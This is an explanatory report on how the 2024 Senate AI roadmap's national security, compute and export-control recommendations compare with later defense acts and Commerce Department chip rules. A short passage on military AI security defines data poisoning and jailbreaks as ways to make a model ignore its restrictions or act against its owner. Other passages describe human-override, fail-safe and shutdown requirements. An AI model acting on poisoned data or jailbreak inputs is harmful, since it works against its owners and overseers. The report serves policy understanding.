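# The 2024 Senate AI Roadmap on National Security, Export Controls and Compute

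## Where the recommendations came from and what they say

On May 15, 2024, four US senators working as the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group published *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*, a 31-page list of AI policy recommendations addressed mainly to the Senate's own committees. The four were Democrats Chuck Schumer of New York, then the majority leader, and Martin Heinrich of New Mexico, and Republicans Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana. The document is usually called the roadmap, a word from its subtitle. Most of it concerns civilian matters such as jobs, elections, privacy, copyright and health care. Pages 18 to 20 cover national security, as do some of the budget requests on pages 5 to 8.

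The roadmap is a nonbinding document, neither a bill nor a resolution. It creates no duty for any agency, and committee chairs can ignore it. The senators described its contents as areas of consensus that "merit bipartisan consideration". They said they wanted to complement the committees' work because AI fits into no single committee's jurisdiction. Their ambitions had narrowed since December 2023, when Schumer (2023), in *Senator Schumer Closing Remarks*, still spoke of drafting "bipartisan, comprehensive legislation". Miller, Lennett and Hendrix (2024) reported in *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap* that by May 2024 he had ruled out waiting for "one huge comprehensive plan" and expected individual committees to turn the roadmap into bills.

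The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter AI regulation, complained mainly about this reliance on committees in its response, *Implementing the Senate AI Roadmap* (2024). It objected that in most cases the senators asked committees to consider frameworks when they could have proposed some themselves. It feared that substantive law would come too late, particularly with an election due that November.

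### The Insight Forums

The senators prepared with three briefings in the summer of 2023, including the first classified briefing for all senators devoted solely to AI. Between September 13 and December 6, the four senators held and moderated nine closed-door meetings, the AI Insight Forums, with more than 150 invited experts. The last forum covered national security.

*Statements From The Ninth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, from Senator Schumer's office, lists twenty-one participants. Ten came from companies, a venture capital firm or the aerospace trade association. Palantir, Anduril, Shield AI and Scale AI, which all sell AI or autonomous systems to the military, each sent a chief executive or president. Five participants came from think tanks and policy institutes, and three were a former senator, a retired colonel and a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear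 weapons laboratory. The remaining three were two civil-liberties advocates and a union president. Miller (2023), in *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker*, judged the forum perhaps the least balanced of the nine.

In *Senator Schumer Opening Remarks*, Schumer (2023) told participants at the start that no discussion of AI for national security could ignore competition with the Chinese government. He put his first questions to Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, who called for more government funding. Many of the company representatives urged the government to "make big bets on AI", and the union president, Matthew Biggs, replied that billions of dollars of taxpayers' money needed strict oversight. According to Michèle Flournoy, a former under secretary of defense whom Miller interviewed, the participants also talked at length about how to attract technical staff, open new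 career routes and speed up security clearances. Page 18 of the roadmap closely follows that part of the discussion.

At the close, Schumer named three points of consensus: American leadership in AI can strengthen national security; keeping that lead takes "robust investments" in the defense AI industry, including research, development and procurement; and China is the only country that can compete with the United States on AI innovation.

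The written statements were more concrete. Gregory Allen had worked on AI strategy at the Department of Defense before he joined the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. In his view the department's own policies and processes held back military AI more than the technology did. Allen, in *Written Statement of Gregory C. Allen*, asked Congress for four things:

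- money for computing infrastructure that the whole department, or at least a whole military service, could share, because each weapons program was providing its own;
- new programs of record, meaning formal acquisition programs with their own funding, for a few high-value uses such as cheap, expendable drones;
- looser rules on requirements and spending, so that commands in the field could test systems and send data back to developers;
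- career tracks that reward AI expertise with promotion.

Scale AI's chief executive, Wang (2023), called in *Written Statement by Alexandr Wang* for $500 million for datasets ready for AI use across the government, including $300 million for defense, plus $100 million for testing and $200 million for putting AI into service in each branch of the military. The senators included an "AI-ready data" initiative in the roadmap but did not specify a sum. Shanahan (2023), a retired general who had led the Pentagon's AI center, also favored larger investments. In *Written Testimony of Lieutenant General John (Jack) N.T. Shanahan*, he also called for talks with China on military AI because he feared that each side would rush untested systems into use out of suspicion of the other.

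Toomey (2023), in *Statement of Patrick Toomey* for the American Civil Liberties Union, attacked a "two-tiered approach" in which most agencies had to follow AI safeguards while intelligence and defense agencies had broad exemptions. Patel (2023), in *Statement of Faiza Patel* for the Brennan Center for Justice, asked Congress to apply the same principles to national security systems, set up independent oversight and pass a comprehensive privacy law. By contrast, Tseng (2023), in *Written Statement*, wanted his company, Shield AI, and its competitors to get regulatory waivers for AI used in national security. The roadmap's national security section contains neither the safeguards nor the waivers, though the senators endorsed a privacy law in another section.

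The source of the export-control items is less clear. Chips and export controls appear in neither Schumer's three points nor the working group's own summary of the ninth forum. Allen, Wang and Shanahan requested nothing on them, although Allen had studied chip controls at length. The eighth forum, held that same morning on catastrophic risks, produced a closer match. Malo Bourgon represented the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of smarter-than-human AI. *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum* (Bourgon, 2023) asked for a registry of advanced AI chips with their location and owners, a larger Commerce Department budget against chip smuggling, and research into ways of verifying what a computing cluster is doing. The roadmap has a budget item much like his and a cautious line about security mechanisms on chips, but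 the senators credited no witness with any item, so the resemblance does not establish that his statement was the source.

### How advice becomes law

A recommendation of this kind can take effect by four routes. The simplest is a bill that a committee approves, both chambers pass and the president signs. Many members prefer a faster route, which is to attach their bills as amendments to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly defense policy law that nearly always passes. Rob Portman, a former Republican senator who founded the Senate AI Caucus with Heinrich in 2019, told the ninth forum that many of the caucus's proposals that became law had done so through the NDAA (Portman, 2023, *Written Statement of Senator Rob Portman*).

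An authorization sets policy but supplies no money. For that Congress must pass an appropriation, which is the third route.

The fourth needs no vote, because an agency can write a rule under powers it already has. Export controls work this way. An export control forbids sending a product, software or technical knowledge abroad, or requires a license to do so. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces these rules for goods with both civilian and military uses. Congress codified the powers in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023) called the statutory language robust. A president can therefore tighten or loosen chip controls without Congress.

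These rules mainly target compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run AI, which comes mostly from specialized chips in data centers. Carlson (2023), in *Teresa Carlson, General Catalyst Speaker Statement*, told the ninth forum that access to compute was the biggest constraint on AI companies. Bourgon saw the same scarcity as a source of leverage, since a government that controls the chips can control who builds the most powerful systems.

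BIS was already using export controls when the roadmap appeared. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. CNAS's *The Cloud Can Solve America's AI Problems* (2023) notes critically that the restrictions covered every buyer in China, including purely commercial ones, and also chips that foreign factories made with American technology. In October 2023 BIS revised the technical thresholds, which then covered chips that Nvidia had slowed down to stay within the 2022 limits.

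### What the senators asked for

The table gives the operative words of each national security item and of the related funding requests. The last column lists any bill, law, deadline or sum the senators attached to the item.

| Page | Subject | Operative words | Bill, law, deadline or sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | Adversaries' research and capabilities | "will collaborate" | none |
| 18 | AI in US cyber capabilities | "encourages", "develop legislation" | none |
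| 18 | AI careers in defense and intelligence | "encourages" | Section 230, fiscal 2020 NDAA |
| 18 | Digital workforce in the armed services | "supports" | none |
| 18 | Security clearances for AI talent | "urges" | none |
| 18 | Lateral and senior entry to the military | "encourages", "develop legislation" | none |
| 18 | Fully autonomous lethal weapons | "encourages", "assess whether" | none |
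| 18 | Leaks of classified information by AI models | "encourages", "work with" | none |
| 18 | Monitoring of adversaries' AI | "encourages", "consider legislation" | none |
| 19 | Artificial general intelligence | "encourages", "better define" | none |
| 19 | Space debris | "encourages", "explore" | none |
| 19 | Energy demand of AI | "encourages", "continue to address" | none |
| 19 | AI-enhanced bioweapons | "encourages", "consider the recommendations" | none |
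| 19 | BIS's management of critical technologies | "encourages", "ensure" | none |
| 19 | New powers over AI, including on-chip security mechanisms | "encourages", "investigate whether" | none |
| 20 | Export controls on powerful AI systems | "encourages", "develop a framework" | none |
| 20 | Classification of powerful AI systems | "encourages", "develop a framework" | none |
| 20 | Agencies' powers to make AI agreements with allies | "encourages", "ensure" | none |
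| 20 | Research institutes with allies | "encourages", "develop legislation" | none |
| 20 | Data analytics against drug trafficking | "encourages", "develop legislation" | none |
| 20 | Digital trade and data flows | "encourages", "work with" | none |
| 5–6 | Research on high-end AI chips | "funding, as needed" | none |
| 6 | BIS computers, staff and monitoring | "funding for" | none |
| 7–8 | Twelve defense priorities | "supports funding" | none |

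The last column has a single entry, a law already enacted. The senators named no pending bill in the national security pages, although on page 6 they asked Congress to pass the CREATE AI Act, citing its number, so that researchers across the country could share computing resources. Rounds had told reporters in December that the group was considering "five or six" bills but declined to name them, according to Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year* (2023).

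The roadmap's verbs also matter for judging what came later. The senators asked committees to develop legislation on four subjects: cyber capabilities, military hiring, research partnerships with allies, and drug trafficking. None of these concerns chips or export controls. On those, the senators asked committees only to ensure that BIS was managing the technology, to examine whether it needed new powers, and to determine when, "or if", controls on AI systems would make sense. The roadmap gives half a sentence to security mechanisms on chips, mentioning the "feasibility of options" for them. A committee could hold one hearing, decide against new powers and still have done what the senators asked.

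The roadmap's best-known figure, $32 billion a year, is for non-defense AI innovation. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created and Schmidt chaired, had proposed that level of spending in its final report. At the ninth forum, Schmidt repeated the proposal in *The AI-Enabled Future of U.S. National Security*. The commission had proposed $8 billion in fiscal 2024, $16 billion in 2025 and $32 billion a year from 2026. The senators kept the final figure but replaced the schedule with "as soon as possible". The roadmap lists BIS's funding under this non-defense spending but doesn't specify its share.

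The roadmap lists defense spending priorities separately and gives no total for them. They include testbeds at the nuclear weapons agency, work against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, more money for the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, and supercomputers inside the Department of Defense. The senators supported funding "commensurate with the requirements" in any emergency appropriation for AI, wording too vague to establish clearly whether a later budget met it.

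### How to tell influence from coincidence

The roadmap's requests are so broad that almost any later measure on AI and security will resemble one of them. Three kinds of evidence can link such a measure to the roadmap, and they differ a good deal in strength.

A link to the roadmap is strongest when it is documented, either because the text of a law, rule or committee report cites the roadmap or because a sponsor says publicly that a bill carries out one of the roadmap's recommendations.

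A shared author is weaker evidence that the roadmap led to a later measure. If Heinrich, Rounds, Schumer or Young sponsored the measure, the same person pursued the same aim before and after, but the roadmap need not have caused the measure. For example, Portman lists Section 230 of the fiscal 2020 NDAA, the one law in the table, among the military AI training measures that he and Heinrich had passed. Heinrich was therefore legislating on AI careers more than four years before the roadmap recommended further action on them.

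Often a roadmap recommendation and a later government action share only a subject, and a third source may explain both. BIS's budget is one example. The Washington Times (2023) reported that, on the weekend before the ninth forum, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo called the bureau dramatically underfunded and said that spending on blocking chip exports to China had to rise sharply. If Congress later gave BIS more money, her department's lobbying would explain the increase at least as well as a line on page 6 of the roadmap.

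## Military and intelligence AI, computing capacity, and cyber and biological threats

Most later legislation on military AI is in the annual defense acts, and Congress has taken up three of them since May 2024. The fiscal 2025 act became law in December 2024 and the fiscal 2026 act on December 18, 2025. The fiscal 2027 act is still a bill. The Senate Armed Services Committee reported its version, *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), in June 2026, and the House passed a different version in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the two versions in mid-October, and on November 17 former congressman Tiahrt (2026) urged passage in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*.

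### Talent and security clearances

Only one of the roadmap's four items on military and intelligence staff asked for legislation, which would make lateral and senior entry into the armed forces easier. The Army acted on that idea without a new law in June 2025, when it used its existing power to commission civilians and made four technology executives lieutenant colonels in the Army Reserve. One of them was Shyam Sankar of Palantir, whom the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group lists as a participant in the first Insight Forum. His attendance is only weak evidence that the roadmap influenced the Army, which did not need the senators' encouragement to act.

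The defense acts offer less. *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) summarizes selected provisions, including a requirement to cover AI in the Defense Department's cybersecurity training (Section 1515), but none on AI careers, lateral entry or faster clearances. The Senate's fiscal 2027 bill would improve the special authority that DARPA uses to attract scientists and engineers (Section 223), but repeal an authority for temporarily hiring students and university faculty (Section 215).

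The senators' only request on security clearances was that committees keep overseeing how the executive branch handles applications. Committees can do this by questioning officials, so the absence of a statute does not show that they ignored the request.

### Autonomous weapons

Defense Department Directive 3000.09 is the main US policy on autonomous weapon systems, which it defines as those that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The department issued it in 2012 and last revised it in January 2023. The directive does not ban such weapons, but it requires a design that lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Senior officials must review most of these systems before formal development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary can waive the review when the military need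 is urgent.

The roadmap asked committees to assess whether to codify parts of this policy or to require something lighter, such as notifications. Codification would stop a secretary of defense from rewriting those parts at will, as he or she can with a directive, because only Congress can amend a statute. A notification requirement would leave the department in control of the policy but make it tell lawmakers when officials change the policy or set it aside.

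Congress has so far relied on notification requirements. Section 251 of the fiscal 2024 act, passed in December 2023, required the Pentagon to tell the defense committees within 30 days of any change to the directive. Section 1066 of the fiscal 2025 act added a yearly report, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Section 1061 of the fiscal 2026 act also requires the Pentagon to report waivers of the directive, describing the weapon, the rationale and the expected duration, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*. Lawfare, a national security law publication, adds that the section gives Congress a view of the Pentagon's legal analysis. All three provisions fit the roadmap's wording, but the first passed five months before the roadmap, so it was not a response to it, and the other two extend the same approach.

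Codification became a serious proposal only in 2026, after the administration began loosening its own policies. On January 9, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI vendors accept "any lawful use" of their models. In a June 5 memorandum on AI in national security, President Trump told the Pentagon to rewrite Directive 3000.09. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, attributes the wave of Senate bills that spring to unease over these revisions.

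The Senate committee's fiscal 2027 text, which it finished on June 10, would write the directive's review process into law and define what human judgment requires. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system and to intervene or shut it down. The system would have to include fail-safes for manual control, give its controllers adequate monitoring data, and keep records of how it selected targets. The text would also create a repository of failures and near misses, and would prohibit AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The committee also urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology, so the text would not slow adoption as such. Much would depend on the Pentagon's operational test office, which would have to confirm that the weapons work against adversaries who adapt. The department's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

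The House text gives the Pentagon more discretion. A May 2026 subcommittee draft of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would direct the department to update the directive itself (Section 1513). The draft is broader than the Senate text in one respect, because the update would have to cover AI that recommends or materially influences decisions on the use of force, even if a person fires the weapon. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called the extension to mission planning a "big change." Liang describes the version that the full committee approved on June 5 as covering many of the Senate's subjects, but less specifically and with more deference to the Pentagon.

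The Senate language largely follows a bill by Chris Coons and Jack Reed, neither of whom wrote the roadmap. This and Liang's account of the motive make the administration's conduct a better explanation for the language than the roadmap's two-year-old recommendation.

Meanwhile, the department has reorganized around these weapons. Senate Armed Services Committee leaders said their bill would permit a new combatant command for robotic and autonomous systems. Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on September 30, before any such bill had passed (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). By December 2, its planners had a memo with near-term deadlines for establishing it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

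### Surveillance, military use and the case for speed

At the ninth forum, Toomey of the ACLU and Patel of the Brennan Center objected to looser AI rules for defense and intelligence agencies. Their objection is especially strong for surveillance, because people seldom learn that an intelligence agency has used an AI system on them, so they cannot contest its errors as they might contest a refused benefit. Outside oversight therefore has to catch and correct errors that people would otherwise challenge through complaints and lawsuits.

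Allen and Tseng, by contrast, had wanted fewer hurdles. The argument for speed is that delay is also risky, because if China fields better systems first, American safeguards will not protect anyone from them. The administration has largely favored speed. Lawfare reports that Hegseth's strategy aims to create an "AI-first" force, and Weaver (2026) reports in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* that the president ordered the military and security agencies in June 2026 to speed up their use of AI.

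The argument for moving quickly is strongest for logistics, maintenance and air defense, where an adversary's progress matters directly. It is weaker for domestic surveillance, since a faster Chinese program is no obvious reason to watch Americans with fewer checks.

Congress gave the civil-liberties groups part of what they wanted. Section 6603 of the fiscal 2026 act calls for testing standards for common uses of AI in the intelligence agencies, with criteria including fairness, transparency, accountability and lawfulness. Patel had also asked for independent oversight, but the Congressional Research Service mentions no outside body that would apply those standards. Amos Toh, Patel's colleague at the Brennan Center, sorted the act's AI provisions by merit in *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions* (Toh, 2025) and expected them to affect warfighting and intelligence work for decades.

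Some of the remaining limits came from a private contract. Liang reports that in February and March 2026 the Pentagon took "unprecedented coercive actions" against the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to drop safeguards against using its models for domestic mass surveillance and in fully autonomous weapons. Such safeguards last only as long as the vendor can resist pressure to drop them, which is a practical reason to put them in law. Yet the Senate committee's fiscal 2027 text is less specific about domestic surveillance than the competing Democratic bills were.

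### Artificial general intelligence

The roadmap asked committees to define AGI with the help of experts, estimate its likelihood and the size of its risks, and build a policy framework on the results. The nearest provision in law, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (U.S. Congress, 2025), gave the secretary of defense until April 1, 2026 to set up a steering committee on advanced AI. The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee, which must meet at least every three months.

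Its main task is to develop a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI that is more advanced than any existing system, including systems that "approach or achieve" AGI. It must forecast which technologies could lead to such systems, assess whether adversaries are pursuing AGI and develop defenses against its use. It also has to produce a strategy for keeping people in charge, including technical means for humans to override AI.

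Section 1535 matches the roadmap more closely in subject than in substance. It uses the term AGI four times without defining it, though it has a definitions subsection. The committee must forecast "trajectories", which may lead it to estimate likelihood but does not require it to. It studies mostly military risks, such as enemy use and loss of command. The senators had asked about the risks of AGI in general, which would include accidents in civilian laboratories and harm that no adversary intended.

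The membership is also narrow. Congress named thirteen senior defense posts and let the secretary choose the rest, who may include representatives of the department's innovation centers. The secretary could add outside experts but does not have to.

Six days after the April deadline, the Congressional Research Service described the mandate but did not report whether the committee existed. The findings are due to Congress by January 31, 2027, and the deputy secretary must publish the unclassified part. Because the whole section expires on December 31, 2027, it is a poor response to a neighboring item in the roadmap, which asked for legislation to have intelligence agencies monitor adversaries' progress toward AGI over the long term.

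Section 1535 does not cite the roadmap. A closer precedent is *US Federal Senate Bill SB2604* (2025), introduced on July 31, 2025, which would have created an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" at the Pentagon. Mike Rounds, one of the roadmap's four authors, chaired the Senate Armed Services subcommittee on cybersecurity that year, and Section 1535 is in the act's title on cyberspace. His position makes some influence plausible, but the evidence is at best that the two texts share an author.

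### Defense computing and its energy demand

The senators wanted more supercomputing inside the Defense Department and the staff to run it, and Allen had asked for infrastructure that programs could share. Congress took up both requests in part. Section 1532 of the fiscal 2025 act deals with a department-wide roadmap for high-performance computing. Section 1531 of the fiscal 2026 act amended it to require the secretary to ensure that planners of data centers on military bases consider the centers' energy and usage requirements.

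That amendment is also the provision in the defense acts that comes closest to the roadmap's item on energy, but it covers only military bases. The senators had asked committees to address AI's energy demand nationwide, partly to keep costs down for everyone else. Two sections of the Senate's fiscal 2027 bill extend the military approach, though neither mentions AI in its heading. Section 315 would set grid and power requirements for leases of military property, and Section 318 would order an assessment of the energy supplied to bases and operational forces.

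Access to computing matters as much as the machines do. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1534 ("Digital sandbox environments for artificial intelligence")* (2025) required the department's chief AI officer to establish a task force by April 2026 on "sandboxes", isolated environments in which units can experiment with AI and train it. The task force ends by January 2030. In the House subcommittee's fiscal 2027 draft, Section 1521 would require a plan to modernize the networks for top secret and special access programs, including their AI computing. The roadmap's defense priorities similarly include moving data across special access programs, but the similarity may not reflect the roadmap's influence, since anyone trying to run AI on secret data would meet the same obstacle.

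None of these provisions pays for computing hardware. The roadmap proposed an emergency appropriation for AI, with part of the money going to defense. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* instead recommends about $1.07 trillion through the regular annual process. It proposes $92 billion more than the president's discretionary request and names eight areas for the extra money, including munitions, drones and shipbuilding. AI and computing are not among the eight, although the committee did not present the list as complete.

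### Cyber operations and the security of military AI

The senators asked for legislation on cyber capabilities and got a modest provision. Section 1542 of the fiscal 2026 act adds AI to a yearly review of the budget that US Cyber Command controls. The reviewers must check whether AI investments match the milestones in the department's plan for adopting AI in cyber operations. Congress had ordered that plan in the fiscal 2023 act.

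Lawmakers did far more to protect the military's own AI from attack, which the roadmap had barely mentioned. The main provisions of the fiscal 2026 act are these:

| Section | Who must act | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1512 | Defense Department | A security policy for all its AI, covering counterfeit parts, data poisoning, jailbreaks and unauthorized access |
| 1513 | Defense Department | Physical and cybersecurity requirements for the AI it buys |
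| 1532 | Defense Department | A ban on AI from DeepSeek, High Flyer and covered nations such as China, with case-by-case waivers |
| 1533 | Defense Department | A team to write one framework for assessing AI models, including security and ethics |
| 6601 | National Security Agency | Guidance on defending AI against theft or sabotage by foreign states |
| 6603 | Intelligence agencies | Policies on public AI models in classified environments, and testing standards |
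| 6604 | Director of National Intelligence | Guidelines for removing DeepSeek from intelligence systems |

Data poisoning means corrupting a model's training data, and a jailbreak is an input that makes a model ignore its restrictions. Both can make a system act against its owner's interests without a conventional break-in, so ordinary network security does not protect well against them. LawAI, a research institute on AI law, counts Sections 1513 and 1533 among the act's most notable AI provisions.

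Section 6603 comes closest to a specific request in the roadmap, that agencies work with commercial developers to stop models from leaking or reconstructing classified information. But it governs what agencies do with the models, not the cooperation with developers that the four senators wanted. The Chinese company DeepSeek became widely known in January 2025, eight months after the roadmap, and alarm over its models is enough to explain the two DeepSeek bans.

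Both fiscal 2027 texts would add a system for recording AI failures. The House subcommittee's Section 1501 covers vulnerabilities as well as incidents, from development through operation, and requires the department to fix as well as track them.

### Biological threats

The roadmap asked committees to consider two commissions' advice on AI and bioweapons, particularly on keeping adversaries from obtaining what an AI-enhanced weapons program would need. One was the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress had created in the fiscal 2022 defense act. Todd Young chaired it while helping to write the roadmap, and Eric Schmidt was a member. Young was recommending his own commission's work, so any later success of its proposals is weak evidence that the roadmap itself had an effect.

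The commission published its main report in April 2025. It warned that China was close to overtaking the United States in biotechnology and called for at least $15 billion of federal spending over five years and a coordinating office in the White House. Much of the report concerns the research, manufacturing, investment and supply chains behind industrial strength, and weapons are one of several concerns.

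One of the commission's proposals that became law restricts Chinese suppliers. Section 851 of the fiscal 2026 act, known as the BIOSECURE Act, restricts federal agencies from buying the equipment and services of "biotechnology companies of concern" and from contracting with firms that use them. The White House budget office has until December 18, 2026 to publish a list of these companies. Members of Congress had introduced the bill in January 2024, before the roadmap and the commission's report. It also works in the opposite direction from the roadmap's request, because it limits what Americans buy from China and does not stop an adversary from acquiring equipment, materials or AI tools for a weapon.

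The AI provisions that the Congressional Research Service describes in the same act do not address biological weapons. In the House subcommittee's fiscal 2027 draft, Section 221 would fund prizes for biotechnology research, Section 223 would allow a trial of manufacturing with biological processes near the front, and Section 1822 would open an industrial fund to biotechnology. These sections follow the commission's industrial argument. A separate Senate bill, S. 4656, comes closer to addressing the danger the roadmap described, because its list of "materially concerning model behavior" includes capabilities related to chemical or biological weapons.

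## Export controls: the powers of the Commerce Department and their use on chips and models

Since May 2024 BIS has imposed, suspended, loosened and tightened controls on AI chips and models, and it did so without waiting for Congress.

### How BIS controls an item

The bureau keeps a list of goods, software and technical knowledge that need a license for at least some destinations. The main threshold for AI chips is set in terms of total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform each second multiplied by the length, in bits, of the numbers it processes. Nvidia's H200 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is roughly 15,800.

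The controls depend on the destination and the buyer as well as the chip. The strictest rules apply to Macau and to Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. They also apply to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in those places, wherever the chips would go.

An exporter whose product and buyer both fall under a control must apply for a license. Under a "presumption of denial", officials refuse the application unless the applicant gives them a strong reason to approve it, while "case-by-case" review has no such presumption. BIS can therefore open a market by changing its review policy, without changing the threshold.

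Enforcement comes last. Agents in the United States investigate violations, and export control officers abroad check what foreign buyers do with the goods.

BIS can also bypass the public list by writing privately to a company. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) describes these "is informed" letters, which tell the company that it needs a license for activities that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Commerce has used them fairly regularly for chip exports to China.

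Gregory Allen of CSIS, who had advised the senators at the ninth forum, told a House panel in April 2025 that the executive branch had "really good authorities" but used them slowly, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Should Make Better Use of Chip Export Control Authorities*. Officials had signaled controls on high-bandwidth memory chips in July 2024 but did not impose them until December, which gave Huawei time to build a stockpile meant to last years. Allen also said that the budget of the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security had shrunk since 2022 after adjusting for inflation, while its job had become much harder.

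### Money and whistleblowers

Congress gave the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) $191 million for fiscal 2025. The Trump administration requested $303 million for 2026, although it was cutting many other agencies. The bureau's *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) divides the $112 million increase between enforcement ($106 million and 226 positions) and specialized engineers ($6 million and 19 positions). Axios reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the bureau, told House members the money would pay for nearly 200 agents and raise the number of overseas officers from 12 to 30. The request set aside no separate new money for the bureau's computer systems, which the roadmap had also listed.

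The House Appropriations Committee proposed the full amount, as Export Compliance Daily's *House Funding Bill Backs Big Budget Boost for BIS* (2025) reported. Export Compliance Daily's *Senate Funding Bill Has Smaller Budget Hike for BIS Than House Version* (2025) put the Senate committee's figure at $211 million. The final act, which the president signed on January 23, 2026, provides $235 million, according to the House Appropriations Committee. That is 23 percent more than the year before. The administration's request explains this increase better than the roadmap does, although the increase is about two-fifths of what the administration wanted.

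Mike Rounds, who helped write the roadmap, has tried to get BIS more help without an appropriation. He and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act in April 2025, and the Senate passed it unanimously in May 2026. *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026), from Warner's office, sets out the terms. A person whose original information leads to a fine would receive 10 to 30 percent of what the government collects. BIS would have to open a formal investigation within 60 days of a credible report and update the informant every 30 days. Informants would also receive confidentiality and protection from retaliation, and the fines would pay for the program.

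The bill still needed House approval after the Senate's vote. Its design suits cases in which an employee of a large, solvent company knows about illegal sales. It is less useful against a foreign shell company, because the government may never collect the fine. The 60-day deadline would also add work for an enforcement staff that Congress has expanded far less than the bureau requested. Rounds, a sponsor of the bill, also helped write the roadmap, which did not propose rewards for informants.

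### Chips for China since 2025

The administration has reversed its policy more than once on which chips Chinese companies may buy. In April 2025 it blocked sales of the H20, which Nvidia had designed for China to comply with earlier limits. In July it allowed them again, and Alvarez & Marsal (2025), a consulting firm, describes a deal in which Nvidia and its competitor AMD would give up 15 percent of the revenue. In December the administration approved sales of the much more capable H200.

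The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the H200 decision into regulation on January 15, 2026. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, when an exporter ships them from the United States to users in China or Macau. Several conditions apply:

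- Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the company has shipped to customers for use in the United States.
- The exports may not delay American orders or divert factory capacity from them.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from each shipment.
- The buyer must screen its own customers to keep unauthorized users from reaching the chips remotely.

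The presumption of denial remained for Chinese-owned companies elsewhere, but confusion over an older rule had cast doubt on whether the license requirement for them still applied. BIS had required such licenses since November 2023. In January 2025 the Biden administration moved the requirement into a larger regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS stopped enforcing that May. On May 31, 2026, BIS issued guidance that the old requirement still applied. The law firm Greenberg Traurig (2026) describes it as having remained fully in force. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, however, told senators that Chinese subsidiaries in places such as Malaysia had apparently been able for months to buy servers full of Blackwells, Nvidia's more advanced chips (Feith (2026), in *AI and the American Dream*). Both accounts can be true, since a requirement can remain legally in force while sellers believe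 that nobody enforces it.

Renting chips was a bigger gap in the controls, because a Chinese company could use chips in a foreign data center without importing any. BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). An interim rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 narrows that exemption. Exporters now need a license if they know chips will go into a data center providing more than 12 million TPP (about 760 H200s) to companies based in China or another D:5 country, or in Macau. Operators cannot avoid the limit by dividing the work among linked sites, and those already above it have 90 days to obtain a license.

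Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that the rule requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for qualifying American-owned buyers. The public can comment until January 19, 2027, so the terms may change. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing the rule. Dille's *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (2026) describes the rule as the first policy response to a scandal involving Jensen Huang, Nvidia's former chief executive. The scandal is a more direct explanation of the rule's timing than a Senate recommendation from two and a half years earlier.

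### Selling or denying

Supporters of chip sales to China mainly argue that the revenue pays for the research that keeps American chipmakers ahead, and that Chinese developers who build on American chips remain dependent on American suppliers. They say a ban gives Huawei a protected market. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* adds that controls raise compliance costs and may lose American firms market share abroad. It compares the controls with those the West imposed during the Cold War, which delayed the Soviet bloc's acquisition of technology but did not prevent it.

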